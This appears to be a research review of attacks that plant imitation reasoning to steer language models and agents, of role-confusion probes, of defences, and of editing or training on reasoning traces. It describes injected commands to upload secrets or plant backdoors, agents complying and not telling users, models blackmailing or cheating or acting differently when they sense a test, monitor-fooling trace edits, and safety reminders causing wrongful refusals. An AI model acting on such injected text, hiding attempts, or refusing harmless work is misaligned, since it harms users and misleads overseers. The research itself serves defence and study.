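The models complied with 0% to 4% of the plain requests. With the imitation reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%. On models from three other developers, the attack succeeded 92% of the time for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2 and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

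In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in 0% to 2% of runs on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. When the page also contained imitation reasoning in favour of the upload, the models attempted it in 56% to 70% of runs.

The attacks worked almost as well when the argument was absurd. Some of the imitation reasoning gave an irrelevant detail about the user or the time of day as the reason to comply, and it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. If the model had weighed these reasons as a stranger's argument, it should have rejected far more of the absurd ones.

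The style of the passages mattered a great deal. When Ye and colleagues had them reworded in ordinary language with the same argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing one characteristic phrase lowered it to 42%. The paper attributes the 26% and 42% figures to gpt-oss-20b, but their starting rate of 61% matches the average for all six models, so they may be averages too.

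The targets' training may have contributed to the attack's success. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about safety policies before answering, and the imitation reasoning took the form of such a policy check, so the models may have treated the check as already done. The high success rates on other developers' models suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

### How role probes work

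Ye and colleagues argue that the attack works through role confusion, in which a model mistakes text for its own thought or a user's order because of how the text sounds, regardless of where it came from. They measure role confusion with classifiers called role probes.

To train the probes, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different tags, for the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool roles. They ran the model on all 1,250 sequences and recorded its internal values at every token except the tags themselves. If $h_t$ is the list of internal values at token $t$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

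$P(r \mid h_t) = \dfrac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_s \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)}$

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. Because the wording is the same under every tag, the probe learns only the effect of the tags.

Inside user tags, the reasoning passages in the gardening conversation kept their 85% score for reasoning and scored only 2% for user text. So writing in the style of reasoning changes the model's internal values much as a reasoning tag does, and the real user tag did little to reverse this.

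The probe has to divide 100% among a fixed set of roles, with no option for "none of these", so a high score shows only that the text resembles one role more than the others. The 85% therefore doesn't mean that the model is 85% sure it wrote the text. Tags also had some effect. When Ye and colleagues moved user-style text from user tags to tool tags in four models, its average user score fell by 3 to 12 points, to between 76% and 88%.

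In the attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the imitation reasoning scored 79% for reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded passages. When Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts by score, the attacks' success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

### Does role confusion cause the attack to succeed?

That rise may reflect little more than the difference between two styles of writing, because half of the 626 attempts used the reworded passages, which mostly scored low and failed. Mogford, who reproduced the main effects in gpt-oss-20b, found that the score no longer predicted success among passages of the same style. The paper's lead author, who posts as charlescye, accepts this and suggests that scores vary too little within one style to be predictive.

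Mogford also tried to change the model's internal values without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction barely changed the success rate. Pushing them along a direction chosen to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to show anything. In a stronger test, Mogford replaced the values for the imitation reasoning with those for the reworded version. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25% on 16 questions, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford concludes that the score could track either a cause of the attack's success or something that merely accompanies it.

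In reply, charlescye bases the causal claim mainly on a different experiment, in which text poses as a user's command. Ye and colleagues kept a hidden command fixed and changed only the text around it, using 212 framings that often declared where the command came from. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% when the command had the lowest user scores to 70% when it had the highest. The score also predicted success after they controlled for the declared role. They estimate that each 10-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

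This is better evidence because the command's wording can't explain the difference. But a framing can also make a command look more like an instruction and less like data. charlescye argues that any hidden factor consistent with all the results would have to be the perceived role or a part of it, which makes the dispute partly about definitions. The causal evidence for imitation reasoning is weaker because rewording a passage changes many things at once.

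### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides tags, but a later experiment seems to contradict them. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) had agents summarise a business document containing hidden text. The text was meant to make the agent either give an outside machine access to planted secrets or add a backdoor to a code repository. Adding tags made the attack about five times as successful on one model.

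They wrote the text in three styles: the target model's own reasoning, another model's reasoning, and ordinary instructions. Each style came with and without typed reasoning tags. The table shows success rates over 50 runs, with the secrets task first and the backdoor task second:

| Hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
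| Target's own style | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Other model's style | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The ordinary instructions to take the same actions failed in all 400 runs. MiniMax-M2.5 was most vulnerable to text in its own style, but that text also contained the model's own plan for the task. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the style and the plan.

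The tags didn't matter equally for every model. In another experiment, Illendula and colleagues used short passages, not matched to any model's style, to try to extract customer records that the model had orders to protect:

| Model | Leaked data, no tags | Leaked data, tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts run ten times each, so the difference for Qwen3.8-27B is less certain than it would be with 1,000 different prompts.

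Much of the conflict arises because the two teams tested different kinds of tags. Ye and colleagues tested the tags that the software puts around a message, which an attacker normally can't change, while Illendula and colleagues tested tags that the attacker types inside the message. A typed tag is as easy to fake as a writing style, so a model that responds to it is still judging the source by an unreliable cue. The fivefold increase therefore contradicts the idea that models judge the source by style alone, but it fits the broader claim of role confusion.

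Illendula and colleagues don't specify whether their typed tags reached the models as real markers or as ordinary characters. According to Ye and colleagues, companies that host models typically convert a typed tag into ordinary characters, so the model doesn't receive the real marker. People who run a model themselves can insert the real one. If the typed tags became real markers, the experiment gave the attacker more power than an outsider usually has.

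Models also differ in which cues they use to judge where text came from. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, placed misleading passages in conversations and asked models whether a tool had sent them. Some passages had the style and content of another role, while others were random web text surrounded by fake role markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash often misidentified the text with fake markers but rarely the passages with misleading style and content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markers.

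Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with only two layers could identify every role correctly from the real markers. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model learns to do this, because style and markers almost always indicate the same role in the training data. A model that relies on style therefore rarely makes mistakes until someone gives it text whose style and markers indicate different roles.

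When Edelman and colleagues made text from a tool imitate both the content and the markers of a user's message, agents carried out its request more than 95% of the time on every model they tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Posing as a user can therefore be very effective, even though ordinary instructions failed in the MiniMax and GLM experiment.

Real tags and positions do influence behaviour, though not always as developers intend. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) put the same wrong statement under different real role tags, changing nothing else, and found that the tag affected whether models flagged the error. Yang and colleagues inserted the same harmful text in either the user's input or the model's reasoning. Larger R1-Distill models resisted it better than smaller ones when it was in the input, but not when it was in the reasoning.

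In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, with the operator's policy first. They put the policy either in the real system or developer message or in a user message as labelled text. Contrary to what would be expected, in tasks about choosing tools and writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system or developer message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, with reasoning switched on or off.

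### Removing tags and warning the model

The simplest defence is to delete typed reasoning tags from everything a model receives. This would have prevented most of the successful attacks on MiniMax-M2.5, but untagged text in the model's own style still worked in 8% to 10% of runs.

Illendula and colleagues warn that deleting tags can also move leaks of protected data from the answer into the reasoning trace, where a filter that checks only answers would miss them. Their figures support this for Qwen3.8-27B, where the number of runs that leaked data only in the trace rose from about 18 with tags to 33 without, but not for GLM-5.3-Flash, where it fell from about 19 to 11. Even so, trace-only leaks made up a larger share of GLM-5.3-Flash's remaining leaks. Filters need to check the trace in either case, since about a fifth of all leaks occurred only there.

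The way software formats a document can also affect whether an attack works. Edelman and colleagues found that the default formatting in one set of agent tests stopped their attack on Claude Opus 5. When they used another common format and adapted the attack to it, Claude followed the hidden request 84% as often as it followed the same request from a real user.

Warning the model doesn't reliably help. In an agent transcript from Ye and colleagues, the user warned gpt-oss-20b not to follow malicious commands in the web page. The model first reasoned that uploading secrets wasn't allowed, then accepted the imitation reasoning and uploaded them. In charlescye's experience, explicit warnings can improve resistance somewhat, but it's unclear whether they help models identify the source of the text or just make them notice that it's suspicious.

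Even a model that recognises an attack may not stop it. Illendula and colleagues saw models write in their traces that they were probably under attack, then reveal the protected data in the same traces. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes similar results from an earlier study of Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where a detector had correctly flagged injected text, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

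A user who reads only the final answer may never learn of the attempt. In the business document experiment, the agents nearly always mentioned ordinary hidden instructions but often didn't mention text written in the style of reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that models seldom bring up edited text unless someone asks.

Illendula and colleagues argue that tags make such silence more common, but the effect depended on the text's style. When the text was in MiniMax's style, tags increased silence in all four comparisons, with the largest rise, from 22% to 92%, in GLM-5.2 on the secrets task. When the text was in GLM's style, tags made little difference or slightly reduced silence.

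### Screening for reasoning-like text

Since style matters so much, a filter could look for text that resembles the deployed model's reasoning. Illendula and colleagues propose such a filter but don't test it. An attacker could reword a passage to get past it, but the drop from 61% to 10% suggests that rewording would also make the passage much less effective.

That may not hold for every attack. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studied false reasoning stored in an agent's memory. An existing screen reduced the success of basic forgeries from 100% to 0% but had almost no effect on reworded ones, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the GPT models and 44% on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. An agent may already trust its memory, so a forgery stored there would depend less on sounding like the agent's current reasoning.

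The paper's alternative is to check what the agent actually did, without relying on the model's judgement. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% for both kinds of forgery. The check works for false claims about past actions, but a passage arguing that a harmful request is acceptable may not contain any such claim.

Role probes can also screen text. The software tracks where each passage came from, so it can flag any passage that a probe assigns to a role that doesn't match its source. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations made of random tokens, and the probes separated clean examples from attacks almost perfectly. However, the detection tests focused on text that posed as a user's message, so it's unclear whether the method works as well on text that imitates the model's reasoning.

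Gupta and Tembey got weaker results with an adapted version of the original probes, which measured how much text resembled a system message. In two models, the probe ranked a successful attack above a harmless input 82% and 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 95% and 89%. All of these methods require access to the model's internal values, so customers of closed models can't use them.

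### The cost of doubting one's own thoughts

Models followed absurd text in these attacks even though it was outside their traces, whereas in many earlier experiments they corrected or ignored false text inside them. One likely reason is that a model can redo a wrong sum but can't use calculation to check a statement that a request is allowed. The imitation reasoning also contains a finished decision, like the planted thoughts that made models leave Einstein off their lists.

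So a model can trust a thought that it didn't write. But the attacks don't measure how strongly models rely on their own reasoning. The imitation exaggerated the model's style and scored higher on the probe than real reasoning did. The model also wrote a new trace before answering, and it repeated the false argument there in the examples that Ye and colleagues print. Some of the effect may therefore have come from reasoning that the model wrote itself.

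Ye and colleagues think some of this trust is necessary, because a model that had to reconsider every earlier conclusion would gain little from reasoning. Their original attacks targeted models from late 2025, and they report that the leading closed models now mostly resist them. These models still seem to judge text by its style, rejecting it when it doesn't sound like their own reasoning.

According to charlescye, this defence is bad for safety. If a model learns to rely less on text that resembles reasoning, it may also rely less on its genuine reasoning, which would make the trace a worse guide to what the model will do. The evidence for this side effect is anecdotal so far. Relying less on reasoning may also have benefits, since genuine reasoning can be wrong and a model that acts on any conclusion written in the right style is easy to misuse. But a model that identified its reasoning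 by the real tags could reject imitations without relying any less on its own reasoning.

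## Steering a model by editing its reasoning

A model's operator can write directly into its reasoning trace, while an attacker has to pass off outside text as the model's thinking. Operators normally control a model through its prompt, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words after reading the prompt and overlook a constraint or reason its way to something the operator doesn't want. Editing the trace gives the operator more chances to redirect the model.

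### Adding a sentence when a trigger appears

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* presented a general method for this in 2025. Its intervention function can replace the whole trace so far, but in most of the experiments it only added a sentence. The operator chooses a set $S$ of trigger strings and a sentence $v$, and a program adds $v$ whenever the trace ends in one of the triggers:

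$\mathrm{intervene}(x, r_{<i}) = \begin{cases} [r_{<i}, v] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } S \\ \text{no intervention} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

The trigger determines where the sentence goes. The opening tag puts it at the start of the reasoning, the closing tag puts it just before the answer, and words like "wait" or "hmm" put it where the model is about to reconsider something.

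In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas. GPT-4o extracts this constraint from the request and writes it as a reminder. A script then puts the reminder in the first person, and the program opens the trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The method needs no training and very little extra computation.

### The same reminder in the prompt

The researchers tested this on about 500 requests with constraints that a program can check. A response counted as correct only if it met every constraint in the request. They put the reminder in the prompt, in the trace, in both or in neither:

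| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the trace | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.6% | 62.8% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 82.4% |

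The paper's headline gain is 6.7 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose accuracy rose from 70.4% to 77.1%. Most of this seems to come from repeating the constraint rather than from where it is repeated, since the same reminder in the prompt gained 4.8 points. Across the six models, moving the reminder from the prompt to the trace changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.6 points. A single accuracy figure near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage of putting the reminder in the trace is small and uncertain.

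The trace made more difference when models had to ignore planted instructions. Each of 500 tasks came with a document containing an unrelated instruction, such as to say what a book is mostly made of. The inserted thought was a reminder to follow only the instructions in the task. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ignored the planted instruction 34.8% of the time with no reminder, 46.2% with one in the prompt, 50.2% with one in the trace and 66.4% with both. The quality of its work on the main task didn't change, and it still followed the extra instruction more than 91% of the time when that instruction was part of the task, so it hadn't simply started ignoring odd requests.

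For QwQ-32B, however, the reminder worked better in the prompt (36.2%) than in the trace (31.4%). Even with both reminders, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still followed a third of the planted instructions.

Operators can also control how long a model thinks. Starting the trace with a thought about solving the problem "without thinking too much" shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on maths problems from 3,101 to 2,388 tokens, while accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.0%. A cruder method, which *VERS* (2026) calls budget forcing, ends the reasoning early or appends "Wait" to prolong it.

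### Safety reminders

The largest effects were on safety. *Thinking Intervention* tested models on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Without edits, the R1-Distill models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. Starting the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points, although nothing in that sentence is about harm or refusing.

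This edit reduced compliance with harmless requests by under 2 points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The drop was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, which may be worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Models that were already safer had less room to improve. Refusals of harmful requests rose by about 10 points for QwQ-32B and by 3 to 5 points for a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with extra safety training.

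A longer thought, with instructions to avoid harmful content and check how dangerous the request was, increased refusals of harmful requests by about 10 points compared with the short one. But it also lowered compliance with harmless requests by more than 10 points.

Writing the thought in the first person made little difference. Replacing "I am" with "You are" changed the results on these requests by less than 3 points. In one trace, the model continued in the second person for a sentence, then switched back to "I".

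An operator's sentence may depend less on its style because it is already inside the reasoning tags and surrounded by the model's own thoughts. In the attacks that Ye and colleagues studied, the imitation reasoning was outside the trace, so it had to resemble real reasoning to pass for it, and rewording it cut success from 61% to 10%.

### Why the start often works best

The same safety sentence was less effective in the middle or at the end of the trace. When the prompt also contained a reminder, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B refused about 70% of harmful requests with the sentence at the start and about 50% when it came later. On a second set of harmful requests, scores were 10 to 20 points lower with later placement. The researchers suggest that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned in one direction for a while.

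Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, provide evidence that whether a model will refuse is largely settled early in its reasoning. They cut reasoning traces at several points and generated eight final responses from each point. They measured how undecided the outcome still was as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of responses that refuse. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% of the responses agree. After the first fifth of the trace, its average was already below 0.2 in all four models they tested.

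A classifier could also predict the final decision fairly well from the model's internal values at the first token of reasoning. So a sentence added at the start of the reasoning often has to reverse an existing leaning, which it evidently can do.

An agent's confidence in its decision matters less when the inserted sentence names a different decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added a sentence to an agent's reasoning that declared its second-choice action correct, then made it act immediately. The agent switched every time when the action it would otherwise have chosen had a probability below 70%, and still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A control with neutral sentences of similar form indicated that the sentence's content caused most of the effect. These rates probably overstate the lasting effect, because the agent had no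 chance to reconsider.

Editing the start of the reasoning isn't always most effective. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) used edits to defend Qwen3-32B against planted instructions that adapt to the defence. An edit at the start reduced the attacks' success rate to about 30%, one at the end reduced it to below 20%, and both together worked best. According to the paper, such attacks often change the model's reasoning midway. A check at the end can catch this change, while a reminder at the start comes too early. By contrast, the model sees an ordinary harmful request before it starts reasoning.

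*Thinking Intervention* also examined attention to explain why an instruction can work better in the trace than in the prompt. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, later reasoning tokens attended little to "You are a safe assistant" in the prompt but much more to "I am a safe assistant" at the start of the trace. The paper concludes that the model's reasoning draws mainly on earlier reasoning and little on the prompt.

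This evidence is weak because the detailed comparison covers only one harmful request and the network's last layer. The model also wrote a long trace and complied when the sentence was in the prompt, but refused within a few lines when it was in the trace. The short trace contained little other reasoning to attend to, so the higher attention may partly be a result of the refusal.

### More refusals or better judgement?

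A reminder is most useful if it makes a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested three methods of inserting safety text into the trace, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. The table shows how often models refused with and without a short safety text at the start of the reasoning:

| Model | Harmful, no reminder | Harmful, reminder | Harmless, no reminder | Harmless, reminder |
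|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 31.8% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 69.3% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 52.7% | 68.1% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5% | 77.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

They conclude that such methods either do little or reduce harmful answers while causing more wrong refusals. The reminder did increase wrong refusals in all four models, and Phi-4-reasoning ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. But the gap between the two refusal rates grew from 8 to 20 points in Olmo and from 7 to 18 points in Qwen3-8B, so these two models seem to have become somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

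The harmless requests were evidently tricky, since gpt-oss-20b refused 44.9% of them without any reminder. Ordinary users would probably see fewer wrong refusals.

Ri and colleagues also counted how often a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Switches were rarer with the inserted reminders in nearly every comparison. The models therefore seem to have deliberated less, although developers often describe these reminders as a way to make a model deliberate.

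One way to limit the cost is to insert a reminder only when it seems necessary. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, used the model's own uncertainty as the trigger. After each line of reasoning, their program calculates the entropy of the next token:

$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Low entropy means the model is nearly certain what comes next, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that it is committing to a course. If the entropy falls below 0.5, the program inserts a question about whether the request is safe, at most once per trace by default. With natural logarithms, 0.5 is roughly the entropy when one token has a probability of 80% and another has 20%.

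They compared this with fixed positions in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Position of the reminder | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Trace, always | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Answer, always | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| Trace, at low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

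Inserting the reminder at low entropy preserved most of the model's ability in maths, but the model still refused more than four times as many harmless requests as before. The side effects also extend beyond sensitive topics, since a safety reminder in the prompt lowered accuracy by 25 points on harmless maths problems.

It isn't clear that low entropy identifies the right moment. The method may do less damage simply because it intervenes less often, and the comparison doesn't include a single reminder at a random point.

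### Substitution, random insertion and resampling

The thought-editing experiments of 2026 did test random positions, against two methods that wait for particular phrases:

- Targeted substitution cuts the trace when a listed phrase appears, puts a prepared sentence in its place and lets the model continue.
- Random insertion adds the same prepared sentences at random points without looking for anything.
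- Resampling goes back to just before the listed phrase and regenerates the text until the phrase is gone, up to ten times.

The experimenters tried to steer three models in five settings. In three, they tried to stop a model from blackmailing an executive, cheating on a task, or changing its behaviour when it recognised a test. In the other two, they tried to make a model comply with harmful requests, once without further context and once after telling it that refusing would lead to retraining.

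Random insertion worked best in most settings. Targeted substitution worked best only for cheating, perhaps because its trigger phrases predicted that behaviour better. Resampling didn't help in any of the five settings, however many edits the experimenters allowed. For plain harmful requests, no method had much effect at first, because the model refused almost immediately and left little reasoning to edit. Editing also improved on prompts that the experimenters had already optimised for the same goal.

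This doesn't show that timing is irrelevant, because the methods didn't intervene equally often. Random insertion usually made all the edits it was allowed, while the other two could act only when a listed phrase appeared. Random insertion also tended to start early, when the decision may still have been open, because its insertions were about a tenth of the trace apart on average. A listed phrase may appear only after the decision is made. A fairer test would give the methods the same number of edits at similar points in the trace.

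The two settings with harmful requests also show why companies restrict this kind of access. Steering text can remove a refusal as well as produce one, and *Thinking Intervention* warns that a public interface for it could help people get around safety measures.

### Selecting a thought or rejecting a phrase

The failure of resampling seems to contradict Macar and colleagues, who found that resampled sentences reduced blackmail far more than sentences the model hadn't written. Both sets of experiments used the model's own text but selected it differently. Macar and colleagues kept only sentences with a meaning they wanted, such as doubt. The thought-editing experiments rejected text that contained certain words and accepted anything else.

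Suppose a model is planning blackmail and an experimenter generates 100 possible next sentences, of which 60 continue the plan using the word "leverage", 30 continue it in other words, and 10 express doubt. Rejecting sentences that contain "leverage" leaves 40, of which 30, or 75%, still continue the plan. Selecting for doubt leaves only the 10. Rejecting the word therefore changes the wording more than the plan, while selecting for doubt picks out a thought the model rarely has.

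The two results are compatible, and neither shows whether on-policy text is generally better for steering. Selection can work well if the model sometimes produces the desired thought, but if that happens once in a thousand tries, selection takes a lot of compute. An operator who wants to introduce a completely new idea has to write it. Researchers also use resampling in protocols for overseeing AI agents they don't trust.

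The results for foreign text also differ. Macar and colleagues found that it mostly had little effect on blackmail, but in the thought-editing experiments, inserting it at random reduced blackmail. Repetition may be part of the reason. In one run with a harmful request, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned its way back to refusing after the first substitution but complied after the second. Content may also matter, since some of the steering text stated a firm conclusion, such as that the situation was clearly not a test, while the foreign sentences in Macar and colleagues' earlier study were mostly vague.

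### Text against internal values

An operator can also change the model's internal values directly instead of writing in the trace. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, representing a behaviour, to the values in one layer while the model writes. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with inserting instructions in the middle of the trace. The goal was to get two 8-billion-parameter models to use a particular strategy next, such as making a plan or going back to correct a mistake.

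Language models judged whether the edited continuation showed the strategy more clearly than the unedited one. Inserted instructions succeeded 43% of the time on competition maths and 51% on science questions. An existing form of activation steering reached 62% and 72%, and the new version by Fang and colleagues reached 76% and 87%.

Inserted text worked much better for some strategies than for others. It got models to plan in 49% to 83% of cases but to backtrack in only 12% to 35%. An inserted sentence may fail to trigger backtracking when the model has detected no mistake to go back to.

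The comparison somewhat favours activation steering, because Fang and colleagues chose their internal directions partly for making words typical of each strategy more likely, and a judge may give credit for such words even if the reasoning hardly changes. Still, steering also led the models to correct some wrong solutions, so it changed more than their wording. An advantage of inserted text is that people can read exactly what the operator added. *VERS* combines the two approaches by editing a written explanation of the model's internal values and turning the edit into a direction to add to those values.

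### Missed triggers and contradictory answers

Steering triggered by specific phrases fails when the model expresses the same idea in different words. In the thought-editing experiments, a language model classified 30 cases where targeted substitution failed to steer the response to a harmful request. In 83% of them, the program had missed the steered model's move towards refusal, for example because it searched for words like "refuse" and the model wrote "decline". A longer list of phrases would catch more cases, but also more harmless uses of the same words.

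In the other 17%, the trace followed the edit but the answer didn't. In some of these cases, the trace contained the harmful content and the answer began with a refusal, so the mismatch made the answer safer. But a harmful answer could also follow a cautious trace, so an operator who steers a trace towards caution still has to check the answer.

### An edited trace as a record

Developers read traces to learn what a model is considering, and steering makes those traces harder to interpret. If an operator starts every trace with a thought about honesty, a reader who doesn't know about the edit could mistake that thought for evidence of the model's own good intentions. The model will seldom mention the edit unless someone asks.

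Removing phrases can be worse than adding them, because if a monitor checks for the same phrases, the edited trace looks safer while the behaviour stays the same. In the thought-editing experiments, resampling often removed the listed phrases without changing what the model did. In Montoya and colleagues' type-hint experiments, the behaviour similarly persisted after every detectable mention of a test was gone.

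Operators can reduce the problem by logging every edit along with the text it replaced. They can then tell which words the model didn't write, but everything it writes after an edit may be a response to that edit. To find out how the model would have reasoned without the edit, they have to run it again unedited, several times if the outcome varies.

Some edits may make the trace more informative. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* describes a defence against planted instructions that prompts the model, within its reasoning, to repeat the instructions it intends to follow. Software can then identify where those instructions came from. This helps only if the model lists its real intentions, and attackers can try to make it follow an instruction without mentioning it.

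## Training models to follow their reasoning or to overrule it

Editing a trace steers one response, but a developer can also train a model on edited traces, which changes how it treats its reasoning in every later response. Some researchers train models to overrule bad reasoning, while others train them to depend on their reasoning more. These aims conflict when a trace contains a planted mistake, because training to overrule rewards the model for reaching the right answer anyway, while training to follow can reward it for getting the answer wrong.

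### Borrowed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first tested how easily one model's reasoning misleads another. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the least safe of their models, reason about 313 harmful requests. They planted the first 200 words of each trace in other models' reasoning and let those models continue. Then they did the same with reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter version, the safest R1-Distill model. The table shows the share of safe answers:

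| Model | No planted text | Opening from 1.5B | Opening from 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The paper reports that the safer opening raised scores by 91.7% on average, but most of that increase comes from the smallest model, whose score more than tripled. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than two points. Qwen3-4B lost 11 points, probably because the "safer" opening came from a less safe model.

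Maths showed a similar pattern. Reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%. The large model's reasoning raised the small model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%, slightly above what the large model scored by itself. All five models scored 91% to 92% with the large model's reasoning, so that reasoning may have contained much of the solution.

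### Rewarding recovery

Peng and colleagues' training method, RECAP, first posted in October 2025, gives a model practice at leaving a bad line of reasoning. It changes ordinary reinforcement learning in only a few places:

1. Half of the safety prompts come with a flawed opening of about 500 words. For harmful requests, the opening comes from a weakly safety-trained model and leans towards helping. For harmless requests, it comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusing.
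2. The model continues from the opening 16 times.
3. Other models score each final answer for safety or helpfulness. The reasoning earns nothing.
4. The training makes continuations with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The update covers only the tokens that the model wrote, leaving out the planted ones.

If $R_i$ is the score of continuation $i$, the strength of the update depends on

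$\hat{A}_i = \dfrac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 continuations recover and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each recovery gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the update included the planted tokens, rewarding the recoveries would also train the model to write the harmful opening itself.

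Peng and colleagues trained two models this way and compared them with the same models after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts:

| Test | Llama-8B, ordinary | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safe | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Same requests, unsafe opening planted: safe | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak: safe | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
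| Fortress jailbreaks: safe | 68.9% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| XSTest, harmless requests: helpful | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Fortress, harmless requests: helpful | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Competition maths: correct | 82.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

The paper reports average relative gains of 12.3% on harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness, or about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on harmful requests comes from the version of that test with planted openings, which resembles the training. The jailbreak results are better evidence of a general effect because those tests contained no planted reasoning.

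RECAP's helpfulness gain over ordinary reinforcement learning comes partly from avoiding a loss. Llama-8B scored 90.4% on XSTest before any training, 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 91.9% after RECAP. Maths scores held up, but RECAP planted nothing in the maths prompts, so this doesn't show what happens when a model learns to distrust its calculations.

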